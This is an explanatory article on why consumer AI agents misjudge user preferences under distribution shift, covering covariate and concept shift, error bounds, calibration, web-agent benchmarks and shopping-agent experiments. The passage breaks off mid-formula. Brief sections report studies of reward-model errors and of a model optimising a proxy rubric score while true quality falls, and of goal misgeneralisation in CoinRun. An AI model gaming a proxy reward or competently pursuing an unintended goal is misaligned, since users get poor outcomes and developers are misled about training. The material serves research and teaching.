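# Distribution shift and unstated preferences in AI agents that act for consumers

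## What consumer agents do and how they learn what a user wants

A consumer agent is an AI system that searches, chooses, negotiates or pays on behalf of an individual, the user. It can choose badly even when every part of it works as its designers intended. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never thought to rule out.

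The agent did what the instruction said. Economists would call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it and the result differs from what the principal wanted. In the textbook version, the agent has interests of its own, like an estate agent who pushes for a quick sale to collect the commission. Ellis and Huang, economists at Monash University, are concerned with a different cause, the traveller's difficulty in saying what matters. An agent can also go wrong because what it learned from past data no longer fits the current case.

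### Training, instruction and record

Most current consumer agents run on a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Developers then train the model to give answers that human raters would score highly and to follow a written set of principles, and they often add hidden standing instructions to whatever the user types (Hadfield and Koh, 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents*). The recommendation systems of online shops and streaming services learn instead from billions of recorded customer choices (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, *The Coasean Singularity?*).

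Both kinds of training teach a model about people in general, for example that most travellers dislike long layovers and that someone who buys a printer will soon need ink. The model cannot learn from this training what a particular user wants. At best it learns how people of a certain type tend to trade money against time, and that average is wrong for anyone far from it. Training data also stop at some date, while fares, products and habits keep changing.

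The instruction is what the user tells the agent, in words, to do for a given task. It can include facts that past data could not contain, such as that the trip is for a funeral or that the user hurt their back last week. Users can be as precise as they like, but in practice they type a line or two, and a flight search returns hundreds of itineraries that differ in a dozen ways. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to writing a contract, since a request cannot cover every option in a large set, just as a contract cannot cover every contingency.

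The agent's third source is its record of the user's past, including purchases, choices, conversations and saved notes. Unlike training, the record is specific to this user, and it can include things the user would never think to mention, such as having paid extra for a direct flight on six of the last seven trips. But a new user has no record, and even an established user's record shows only what they chose from the options and prices available at the time, usually without the reasons. An employer may have paid for those six flights, for example. Ellis and Huang, drawing on the economist Hal Varian, also point out that a limited number of choices is compatible with many different preferences. In their own experiment with lotteries, however, past choices were on average a slightly better guide than written prompts.

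A sensible agent would roughly follow the instruction first, then consult the record, which may settle some of what the instruction leaves open. For anything still undecided, it would fall back on an assumption, called a default. In the flight case, an agent that reads "cheapest" literally has almost nothing left to settle, because it picks the lowest fare. If it instead takes "cheapest" to mean something like "I don't want to overpay", it can use both the record and general knowledge about travellers to judge whether a very long layover is acceptable. Which reading an agent adopts depends largely on its training.

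### Kinds of preference, and distribution shift

A stated preference is what a person says they want, such as the traveller's wish for the lowest fare. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want, an idea that economists trace to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. The six direct flights suggest that the traveller is willing to pay for a shorter journey.

A true preference is what a person would want if they were informed and had thought it over, for instance after comparing the layover, savings and refund terms of different flights. People disagree about whether such a preference always exists. Someone who has never had to weigh fourteen hours in an airport against $300 may have no settled preference until asked, and their answer may then depend on how the choice is presented.

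An unstated preference is something that matters to the user but is missing from the instruction. The user may simply have left it out, as the traveller did. It may be hard to put into words, like the feel of a neighbourhood. Or it may not have formed yet, because the user has never seen the options that would prompt it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on. Suppose an agent has booked two years of solo work trips for a user who always took the earliest departure. The user now asks for a flight for two adults and a three-month-old baby. The agent correctly learned a real pattern, but that pattern is a poor guide to this booking. General knowledge can also become outdated. For example, an airport may stop being an easy place to change planes when a terminal closes.

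These two mechanisms make each other worse. When an instruction leaves something out, the agent falls back on what it has learned, and an outdated pattern can then decide the outcome. If the parent had typed "nothing before nine, we have a baby", the old habit of early departures would have done no harm.

Errors from training also reach every user of the same model at once. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents' mistakes cancel out in market prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and unbiased. But if many agents share a bias, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

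### The user's limits and the agent's limits

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two reasons an agent may fail to learn what a user wants. The first is articulation limits, which arise because users cannot fully or consistently specify their preferences. For example, ranking the whole Netflix catalogue, or comparing its titles two at a time, is impractical even for someone who could in principle produce such a ranking. A catalogue of 5,000 titles contains about 12.5 million pairs. The second is synthesis limits, which arise when the agent misinterprets what the user did say, either through a bad inference or through hallucination, in which a language model makes things up.

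The harm from either limit depends on how many factors matter to the choice. Shahidi and colleagues contrast selling a home with buying one. The seller wants a high price and a quick sale, so the agent needs to learn only how much money the seller would give up to sell a month sooner. The buyer may care about location, commute, schools, safety, size and layout, style, the age of the building, price and resale value. Even if those nine factors combined as a weighted sum, the agent would need eight exchange rates between them. If the weight of one factor depends on another (a long commute matters less to someone who can work in a spare room), the agent may also need to learn how as many as 36 pairs of factors interact.

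The contrast is a little too simple, since some sellers care who moves in or need three months to pack. Still, Shahidi and colleagues draw a useful prediction from it, that people will adopt agents sooner for choices in which few things matter. A flight falls somewhere in the middle, since the choice depends on fare, duration, stops, departure time, baggage and refund terms.

Small errors about each factor also add up. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for matches for the people they represent. The clones can search an infinite population with very little effort, but each is a slightly wrong copy of its human. When enough dimensions matter, people do better by searching in person among just two candidates. The result concerns matching people with people, and choosing a flight involves far fewer dimensions than choosing a spouse, but it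 shows that a very large search can be of little use when the searcher has an imprecise idea of the goal.

The long layover can be described as a failure of articulation or of inference. Ellis and Huang treat it as a failure of articulation, because the traveller never mentioned layovers. But a good human travel agent would have phoned before booking such a ticket, or passed over it without asking, which suggests a failure of inference. How much a user has to say depends on how much the agent can work out, so the line between the two limits moves as models improve. It probably won't disappear, because a better agent could infer that most people hate long layovers, but not that this traveller has a sister in Los Angeles and would enjoy a day there.

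### Bad purchases with other causes

A bad flight booking may have other causes. The agent may be incompetent and book the wrong month or invent a baggage allowance, or a seller may have manipulated it. As agents handle more purchases, sellers gain more from finding and exploiting weaknesses in how agents choose. Shahidi and colleagues compare this to the "black-hat" tricks that websites use to climb search rankings.

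The company that provides an agent may also be serving its own interests. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Meta is counting on transaction fees from online checkouts to offset the cost of running Muse, its free personal agent. Such fees give Meta an incentive to favor completed purchases, including those the user would have done better to postpone, but that incentive is far from evidence that Muse steers anyone.

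These problems can arise without the two mechanisms described earlier. Even if the agent never misreads a page, the sellers are honest, and the provider has no stake in the outcome, the traveller can still get the layover and the parents can still get the dawn departure. More reliable software helps with wrong dates, and rules on fees help with a self-interested provider, but neither gives the agent the information it lacks, such as the fact that the parents have a baby.

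Real cases will often be mixed. Shahidi and colleagues class hallucination, which counts here as incompetence, as a synthesis limit. A seller who wants to exploit agents has good reason to look for the features that users forget to mention, such as a restocking fee.

### What agents may do in late 2026, and who uses them

As of December 2026, consumer agents can recommend products, fill a basket and pay. Recommendation is by far the most common use. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 69% of US consumers planned to use AI in their holiday shopping, mainly to find deals, compare prices and summarise promotions. About 61 million US consumers start their shopping research with AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

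Agents that can also complete a purchase reached a broad public only in the autumn. Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on September 8. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports, based on the company's announcement, that Muse can book travel, open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate. On November 13, OpenAI launched a payment service for its own agents, initially for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and that the company eventually wants agents to have more control.

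What an agent may do also depends on the shop. PYMNTS found retailers divided in October:

- QVC, the television shopping company, lets agents complete purchases.
- Walmart lets shoppers pick its products inside Google's Gemini, at which point Walmart's own agent takes over the basket.
- Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout.
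- Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own.

Figures on use need careful reading because they count different things. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites on November 30 was 91% higher than the year before. That figure counts people who clicked a link in an AI service, some of whom then bought something themselves.

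Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts only orders that an agent placed. It found 197 times as many from November 26 to 30 as in the 2025 peak season. Muse placed 53% of agent orders in the week to November 29. The average agent order over the peak season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Over the three months to November 29, travel had the highest average agent order of any category, at $509. The data cover only merchants that use Forter's fraud screening, and Forter sells services to shops that deal with agents.

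A 197-fold increase can still leave a small total when the starting point is close to zero. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, Landymore reports, citing the *New York Times*. That equals about one dollar in 2,000 of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed in the same period of 2025. Distrust may partly explain the small share, since most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026). Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, told the *Times* that the technology was three months old and that the people who use it seem to be coming back.

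## How a model trained on past data fails when conditions change

Statisticians describe distribution shift in terms of two quantities, P(X) and P(Y|X). Here X is everything the agent can take into account, such as the instruction, the date and the record of earlier orders, and Y is the choice that would suit the user. P(X) describes how often each kind of situation comes up. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", describes which choice is likely to suit the user in each situation.

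In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). The flight with the baby was an example because the kind of trip was new to the agent, but what made a good family booking had not changed. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so a request that looks the same as last year's now has a different right answer.

### A grocery example

Take an agent that puts together a household's grocery orders. It gets 95% of ordinary orders right but only 60% of holiday orders, which are larger, involve guests and seldom appear in its data. When a tenth of the orders are holiday orders, its overall accuracy is

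0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

In December half the orders are holiday orders, and accuracy falls to

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%.

The agent is as accurate on each kind of order as it was before, but it now gets more of the hard ones. This is pure covariate shift, and it is fairly easy to deal with. Anyone who knew the two accuracy figures and the December mix of orders could have predicted the 77.5%.

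Suppose that in March a doctor diagnoses the user with coeliac disease, in which gluten, a protein in wheat, barley and rye, damages the gut. The diagnosis doesn't change the order history, and the user still types "the usual". If 60% of the baskets that used to be right contained bread, pasta or beer, those baskets are now wrong, and accuracy when a tenth of orders are holiday orders drops from 91.5% to about 37% (91.5% × 0.4). The mistakes are also more serious than a dinner spoiled by missing cranberry sauce, because a wheat loaf can make this user ill.

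Whether the diagnosis counts as concept shift depends on what X includes. If the agent could read the user's medical notes, "a user with coeliac disease" would be a new kind of case, and the right basket for such a user would be the same this year as last. The diagnosis produces concept shift only because the agent can't see it. Consumer agents probably often face concept shift for this reason, such as when a user has a baby, loses a job or has a teenager who stops eating meat. In these cases, the same missing fact causes both the shift and the unstated preference.

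### A bound on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much error to expect when a model learns in one setting and then works in another. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from many people's email and then goes to a new user. Call the old setting S (for source), the new one T (for target) and the model's decision rule h. Their result, in its simple form, is

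ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error rate in the new setting. The terms on the right are:

- **ε_S(h), the source error:** how often the rule is wrong in the old setting.
- **d(S, T), the divergence:** how differently the old and new mixes of cases can make rules behave. Take any two rules the model could have learned, and measure how often they disagree in the old setting and how often in the new one. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of rules. Two rules may fit the training data equally well and still disagree about holiday orders, for example.
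- **λ, the joint error:** the error in the old setting plus the error in the new one, for the single rule that does best on the two together. A large λ means that no one rule serves both settings.

The proof compares h with the best shared rule, h*. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. By the definition of the divergence d, they disagree at most ½ d more often in the new setting than in the old. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h in the new setting is therefore at most its error in the old setting, plus ½ d, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors in the two settings.

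Ben-David and colleagues state the theorem for yes-or-no predictions, but the same proof works for any choice that is counted as either right or wrong, such as a grocery basket. The theorem's terms for the grocery agent are as follows, assuming the model could in principle have learned the perfect rule for each setting.

| | December (half holiday orders) | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 8.5% | 8.5% |
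| Half the divergence | 40% | 0% |
| Joint error λ | 0% | 60% |
| Bound on new error | 48.5% | 68.5% |
| Actual new error | 22.5% | 63.4% |

In December the share of holiday orders rises by 40 percentage points, so two rules that differ only on those orders will disagree 40 points more often. After the diagnosis the mix of orders stays the same, so the divergence is zero. But any single rule must be wrong about the gluten baskets either before or after the diagnosis, so λ is 60%.

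The December bound is loose because it covers every agent with an 8.5% source error, including one that gets most holiday orders wrong. Setting λ to zero is also optimistic. As *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out, λ is zero if the right answers stay the same and some rule the model can represent gives all of them, and real models rarely have such a rule. So the bound is a poor forecast of an agent's error rate. It is more useful for showing which part of the risk a company can measure from its agents' inputs.

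### Detecting a shift

A company can estimate the divergence without knowing the right answer for any input. Ben-David and colleagues suggest pooling old and new inputs and training a second model to tell them apart. The estimate ranges from 0, if that model does no better than chance, to 2, if it separates them perfectly.

In the grocery case, the best strategy is to guess "December" for each holiday order and "earlier" for the rest. This mislabels 10% of the old orders and 50% of the new ones, so the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.10 − 0.50) = 0.8, half of which is the 40% in the table. A company could run this test every night on all its agents' orders and get a warning in the first week of December.

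The same test detects no shift in the coeliac user's orders, because the inputs from before and after the diagnosis are alike. The diagnosis raises only λ, which depends on the right answers in the new setting. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating λ usually takes at least some labelled data from that setting, meaning cases with the right answer attached.

Better algorithms can't solve this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that two new settings can be consistent with the same past data but require different answers, so a method that learns only from the past cannot guarantee low error in both. For example, two users with identical order histories may need different products if one received a diagnosis this morning. The paper also describes a newer approach, testable learning, in which the learner gets unlabelled data from the new setting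 and must either produce a rule with low error or reject the data. That could protect users in December, but it would not help with the diagnosis, because a learner without new answers has no grounds for rejecting inputs that look normal.

For a grocery agent, the labels have to come from the user, through a corrected basket, a return or a remark in the chat. Three corrections in a row can be strong evidence that something has changed. If the agent used to get 8.5% of baskets wrong and its errors were independent, any three consecutive baskets would all be wrong only about once in 1,600 times (0.085³). But a user who gives unwanted bread to a neighbour without telling the agent provides no label, and waiting for three wrong baskets could harm a user with coeliac disease.

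Once corrections arrive, the agent has to weigh a handful of new cases against years of old ones. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse a model that minimises a blend of the two errors, with weight α on the new cases and 1 − α on the old. The blended error can differ from the true new error by at most (1 − α) × (½ d + λ). At equal weights, this limit is 20 points for the December shift and 30 points after the diagnosis. A higher α lowers this limit but makes the agent depend on very few examples, some of which may be unrepresentative (perhaps the user sent the pasta back because the packet was torn).

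### Why confidence falls less than accuracy

Letting an agent act only when it is confident is a less reliable safeguard when conditions change, because a model that was calibrated on past data often becomes overconfident. A model is calibrated if, among the choices to which it gives 90% confidence, about 90% turn out right. Developers can check this only on data they have.

Under pure concept shift, the agent's confidence stays the same because the agent computes it from the inputs, X, which look the same as before. After the diagnosis, the grocery agent is still 91.5% confident on average, but it is right 37% of the time.

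Under covariate shift, whether an agent stays calibrated depends on how well it tells hard cases from easy ones. An agent that reports 95% confidence for ordinary orders and 60% for holiday orders stays calibrated whatever the mix. An agent that reports 91.5% for every order is also calibrated on the old mix, because its average confidence equals its average accuracy. But it still reports 91.5% in December, when holiday orders are more common and its accuracy is lower, so it becomes overconfident.

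Many models presumably fall somewhere between these two. An agent might report 92.5% confidence for ordinary orders and 82.5% for holiday ones, which again averages 91.5% on the old mix. In December its average confidence drops by four points, to 87.5%, while its accuracy drops by fourteen. Training does little to correct this overconfidence because holiday orders make up only a tenth of the data. It does nothing to correct overconfidence on kinds of cases that never came up in training, since the agent made no mistakes on them to learn from.

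Something similar happens when shopping assistants have to state prices. BeSeenByAI, a company that helps websites get cited by AI systems, took 136 websites that showed no prices and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search on, what each brand cost. According to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026), 78.5% of the answers still gave a price. For 50 comparison pages that did show a price, 96.7% of the answers gave one, so the rate was only about 18 points lower when the best evidence was missing. Some of the prices given for the 136 websites may have been right, because about a third of the answers cited no page of the brand's own and review sites do list prices. BeSeenByAI also ran the test only once and has a commercial interest in the subject.

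### Measured losses with unfamiliar people

Research on distribution shift in consumer data is older than today's agents. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes a task in which a model reads an Amazon product review and predicts its star rating. The model is trained on reviews by one group of people and tested on reviews by others. In the version that *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes, the training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people and the test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 others.

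In *WILDS*, the model's average accuracy was 71.9%, but its accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. For a tenth of reviewers, it was 53.8% or less. If all reviewers had been equally easy to predict, chance alone would have put that cutoff at 65.4%, so the model was in fact less accurate for some people than for others. Accuracy was also lower for new reviewers than for reviewers in the training data, though the model did badly on the lowest tenth of both groups.

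Part of the difficulty is concept shift between people, where the same text has different right answers. One reviewer may write "Does the job" and give five stars, while another writes it and gives three. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* tested a partial remedy by showing the model 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings. Accuracy improved both on average and for the weakest tenth of reviewers. The extra reviews gave the model information about the reviewer that its input had lacked, much as a user's record does for a consumer agent. The method helps only to the extent that how people write indicates how they rate.

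### Measured losses on unfamiliar websites

An agent that buys things has to operate websites whose designs change over time. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) isolates the effect of these changes using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six designs modelled on different eras of the web. The shop lists about 1.18 million real products taken from Amazon. The 231 goals and the underlying data are the same in every design, so any difference in success comes from the design.

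The table gives the percentage of tasks that a small open model, Qwen-3 4B, completed on each design when it worked from a text description of the page. Design 1 is the oldest, design 5 resembles today's sites, and design 6 is a plain, minimal version.

| Sites used for extra training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Design 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
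| Design 5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on the oldest design raised the model's score by one point on that design but lowered it by nine points on the modern one. The losses grew with the distance between designs, and the score fell from 23.0% on design 1 to 9.7% on design 5. Training on five designs carried over well to a sixth that the model had never seen. That training also used about five times as many examples, which may explain some of the higher overall score but doesn't obviously explain why the score held up on a new design.

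Success rates varied more across designs for agents that worked from images. The success rate of Qwen-3 VL 8B varied by 7 to 8 percentage points when it read the page's code or text, but ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% when it worked from screenshots with labels on the clickable elements. On the modern shop, pop-up advertisements interfered with some purchases. Human testers completed about 97% of the tasks on every design.

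These models are far weaker than the ones behind commercial agents in late 2026, so their performance levels are a poor guide to how well Muse or ChatGPT would do. The pattern is more likely to apply to commercial agents, at least those whose developers trained them heavily on a few popular shops.

*GTA* (2026), which generates long tasks for web agents, found a bigger gap, but its comparison was less controlled. The agents it tested scored up to 82% on WebVoyager, an older benchmark, but often below 20–30% on new sites. Tasks that required information from two sites were harder still, with a success rate of 4.2% for the pair Drugs.com and CVS Health. *GTA* suggests that agents had overfitted to repeated patterns in the older benchmarks. But the new tasks differ from the old ones in more than the website, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar sites.

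Website changes are mostly covariate shift, because the page looks different but the right purchase is the same. They can also include concept shift. For example, if a shop changes its "Continue" button to place the order instead of opening the basket, the correct click changes even though the page looks the same.

### Outdated facts and prices

A language model without web access faces concept shift whenever a fact changes after its training data end, because the same question now has a different answer. *TiEBe* (2025) asked models about notable world events from different years and found that accuracy dropped for 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' training cutoffs. Most of the models also declined to answer more often for that period, so their responses reflected the gap in their knowledge to some extent.

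*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six small models on 3,511 questions each. The model with the earliest cutoff (Llama-2, September 2022) gave the most outdated answers and the most invented ones.

A model could make up for this by looking up whatever has probably changed since its cutoff, but models are often wrong about when that was. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared developers' stated cutoffs with those the models reported. Anthropic's stated cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4 was January 2025, but the model's answer was April 2024. For a version of Gemma 3, Google's date was August 2024 and the model's was November 2023. Several other models also gave dates that were too early. An early date is safer than a late one because it gives the model more reason to check for changes.

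Shopping assistants now routinely search the web, but they still sometimes give wrong prices. The company Product.ai asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions. The News International reports that 85% of the 913 price answers the company could check matched the current listed price, and that the median error among the rest was $300.

In the same research, 86% of questions produced a factual conflict, such as contradictory prices, conflicting specifications or old products presented as current. The headline of Cawley's *Study* (2026), an article on the research, misstates this figure as how often the assistants are wrong. It is not an error rate, because one assistant can be right while another contradicts it. Product.ai's researchers also found that prices were almost always either exactly right or badly wrong. The wrong prices look more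 like prices for a different model or version than the result of ordinary price drift, though Cawley's article doesn't establish the cause.

### Reward models outside their training data

Developers often train an agent using a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would approve of. The reward model is trained on its own data, so it too can make errors when conditions change, and the agent then learns those errors.

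*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which a reward model was 72.3% accurate on familiar kinds of prompts and responses. Its accuracy fell to 65.69% when the experimenters replaced some words in the responses with random ones. The survey also reports losses of up to 7% from a more natural change, in which the responses came from a different language model. Those losses were for judges trained with DPO, a method that has no separate reward model and uses the language model itself to score answers.

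*SoliReward* (2025) found no loss. Its reward model, which checks generated videos for physical errors and deformities, scored 78.48% on videos like those in its training data and 80.08% on videos from newer generators. One possible reason is that errors such as a warped hand look much the same whichever program made the video.

Continued training on a flawed score can make a model worse at unfamiliar tasks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models against rubrics, which are checklists for grading an answer, and then tested them on questions from outside the training domain. On difficult medical questions, a stand-in score for quality and a separate measure of true quality rose together at first. True quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the stand-in score kept rising to 72%. In a parallel experiment with science questions, true quality fell 22 points from its peak within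 600 steps. The reward on familiar questions was close to its maximum in both experiments, so a developer who watched only that number would have thought training was going very well. It is uncertain how far this applies to shopping, but an agent that trained on routine orders and then has to plan a wedding is in a similar position.

### How far broad pretraining and live search help

Developers have a good answer to much of this problem. Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, covers so much text that few situations are wholly new to today's agents. Agents can also look up whatever has changed since then, which helps with a different kind of shift.

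Broad pretraining helps mainly with covariate shift. If the training data already contain holiday dinners, family trips and thousands of shop designs, a change in the mix gives the model more cases it can already handle. In the grocery example, the 60% rises towards 95%, so the mix matters less. The *TimeWarp* results fit this, since the general-purpose Qwen-3 4B varied by less than five points across designs until further training on a single design made it brittle. Pretraining can't help with an answer that changed after the data ended, and a model that has seen the old answer many times may be more likely to keep giving it.

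Live search helps with concept shift when the new answer is public. Prices, stock, opening hours and recalls can change while the user's request stays the same, and a lookup adds the missing fact to X. For example, OpenAI's shopping research feature searches for current prices and availability while it compares products. However, OpenAI warns in *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) that the feature may get both wrong, and advises users to check the shop's own site.

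A model that can search the web may still give outdated answers, partly because it doesn't always read the pages it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models with web search on facts that had changed after their training cutoff. The models frequently answered from the snippets in the search results without opening a page, and most of the outdated answers and unfaithful citations came from those cases. Developers can work on this fault, for instance by making an agent open the product page before it quotes a price.

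*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that an outdated passage in the prompt often led models to give an older answer, even when they had given a more current one without the passage. A search that turns up a three-year-old review could therefore make an agent's answer worse.

BeSeenByAI also audited 1,101 pricing pages and found that about a third showed no price that software could read. Roughly four in ten of the companies behind those pages had left the price out on purpose, often because they give quotes only on sales calls.

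Neither remedy can detect concept shift that is private to the user. No website lists this user's coeliac diagnosis, and pretraining data contains only the general fact that some people have the disease. Both remedies become very useful once the user mentions the change. From the words "I can't eat gluten any more", a broadly trained model can infer that ordinary beer and most soy sauce are also ruled out, and a search can find which brands of oats are certified gluten-free. But the agent first needs that sentence, or something in the record that implies it, such as a sudden run of searches for rice flour.

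## Why equally capable models choose differently when data and instructions are silent

Two models can do equally well on every test their developers run and still choose differently in cases the tests don't cover. This happens when several decision rules fit the training data equally well and the models learn different ones. Researchers call such training underspecified.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines a model's starting point and the order in which it sees its data. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied far more on pixelated ones. Similarly, copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease performed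 alike on images from familiar cameras but differed on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

More ordinary photographs would probably not have removed the difference, because all 50 copies already handled those well. Only cases where the rules disagree can distinguish them, and a consumer's past purchases may include very few such cases.

### Fifty flights that leave the question open

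Suppose an agent has the records of 50 flights that a traveller booked without help. Each time the traveller took the cheapest flight, and each time it was also nonstop. To cover the possible rules, let the agent pick whichever flight has the lowest value of

fare + v × number of stops,

where v is the cost in dollars that the agent assigns to a stop. With v = 0, it always buys the cheapest flight. With a very large v, it always buys a nonstop. Because the two coincided in the past, every v from zero upwards predicts all 50 bookings correctly.

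For the 51st trip, the nonstop costs $420 and a flight with one stop costs $310. Two agents have had perfect scores up to this trip, but the one with v below $110 buys the flight with the stop, and the one with v above $110 buys the nonstop.

The 50 bookings give the agents no evidence for one rule over the other. Suppose each rule, if true, predicts the traveller's choice with 95% probability. One agent starts out 80% confident in "cheapest" and another starts at 30%, with the rest of their confidence on "nonstop". Under Bayes' formula, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, each booking multiplies the odds between the two rules by 0.95/0.95, or 1, because it is equally likely under both. After 50 bookings, the agents are still 80% and 30% confident in "cheapest".

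Now the traveller books the $420 nonstop in person. That choice is 19 times as likely under "nonstop" as under "cheapest" (0.95/0.05). The first agent's confidence in "cheapest" drops from 80% to 17%, and the second's from 30% to 2%. This one booking, in which the cheapest flight was not the nonstop, changed the agents' estimates more than the previous 50 did. But it shows only that avoiding a stop was worth at least $110 to the traveller on that trip.

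Until such a booking occurs, the agent's starting confidence determines what it buys. A model picks up something like the 80% or the 30% from pretraining, from the people who rated its answers, and partly from chance, without any developer writing it down. A perfect record can therefore mislead a user who is deciding how much freedom to give an agent. Fifty good bookings show that it can handle trips on which the cheapest flight is also nonstop, but they are almost no evidence about other trips.

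### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

When a system acts over many steps, underspecified training can produce goal misgeneralisation, in which the system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels made this failure much rarer, much as one separating booking corrected the two flight agents.

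Tests of shopping agents can easily miss this kind of error. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) points out that researchers usually judge an agent only by whether it completes the task, such as finding the right item or filling in a form. Two agents can get the same score on such a test even if they choose between products very differently.

The paper's experiments varied prices, ratings and sales cues such as "best seller" in a realistic web shop, with 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. According to MIT Media Lab, the models followed simple, brittle rules of thumb, and a user preference such as a tight budget acted almost like a hard rule. Most people with a tight budget would still pay a dollar more for a kettle that lasts. An agent that always buys them the cheapest kettle competently pursues the wrong goal, although the experiments don't show whether training produced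 the rule the way it did in CoinRun.

### What agents buy for "a typical person"

The most detailed evidence on what agents do when the user has said almost nothing comes from a simulated shop called ACES. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) stocked it with eight real Amazon listings for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. They showed the agent a screenshot of the eight listings for one kind of product, arranged in two rows of four. They told it that the shopper had no particular requirements and asked it to judge "what would work well for a typical person". The agent then explained its reasoning and put one product in the basket.

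The October 2025 version of the paper gives detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allouah and colleagues revised the paper that December, and their poster for the revision (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues) names three newer models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The poster describes the same general pattern, including large differences between models. Even these models are about a year old, so the effects may well differ in size in the agents people use today.

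Allouah and colleagues asked the three older models to stay within a budget or to buy a particular colour or brand, and all three made almost no errors. When the prompt gave no requirements, the models chose differently. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of trials with fitness watches, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it in about 25%. Random choice among the eight watches would give 12.5%. Some products never sold, including the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers.

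These figures don't show which model chose best, because the experiment has no real shopper whose preferences could be compared with the choices. But two people who type the same few words into different agents are likely to get different watches, and neither will know that the choice of agent caused the difference.

Some other trials did have a right answer. When one of eight otherwise identical listings had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. GPT-4.1 also failed to choose a slightly cheaper but otherwise identical product in about 9% of trials. The models made fewer errors when the gaps were larger. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, but they may still disagree about which watch suits a typical person.

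### How ACES measures each model's trade-offs

To find out what drove the choices, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each kind of product. They randomly shuffled positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts, and attached tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement). The randomization lets them attribute differences in how often the agent chose a product to these changes.

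They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying choices among several options. It gives each product j a score:

V_j = position + tags + b₁ × ln(price) + b₂ × rating + b₃ × ln(number of reviews) + θ_j

The terms for position and tags are fixed bonuses or penalties, ln is the natural logarithm, and θ_j stands for whatever else makes the product attractive, such as its brand or picture. The probability that the agent picks product j is then

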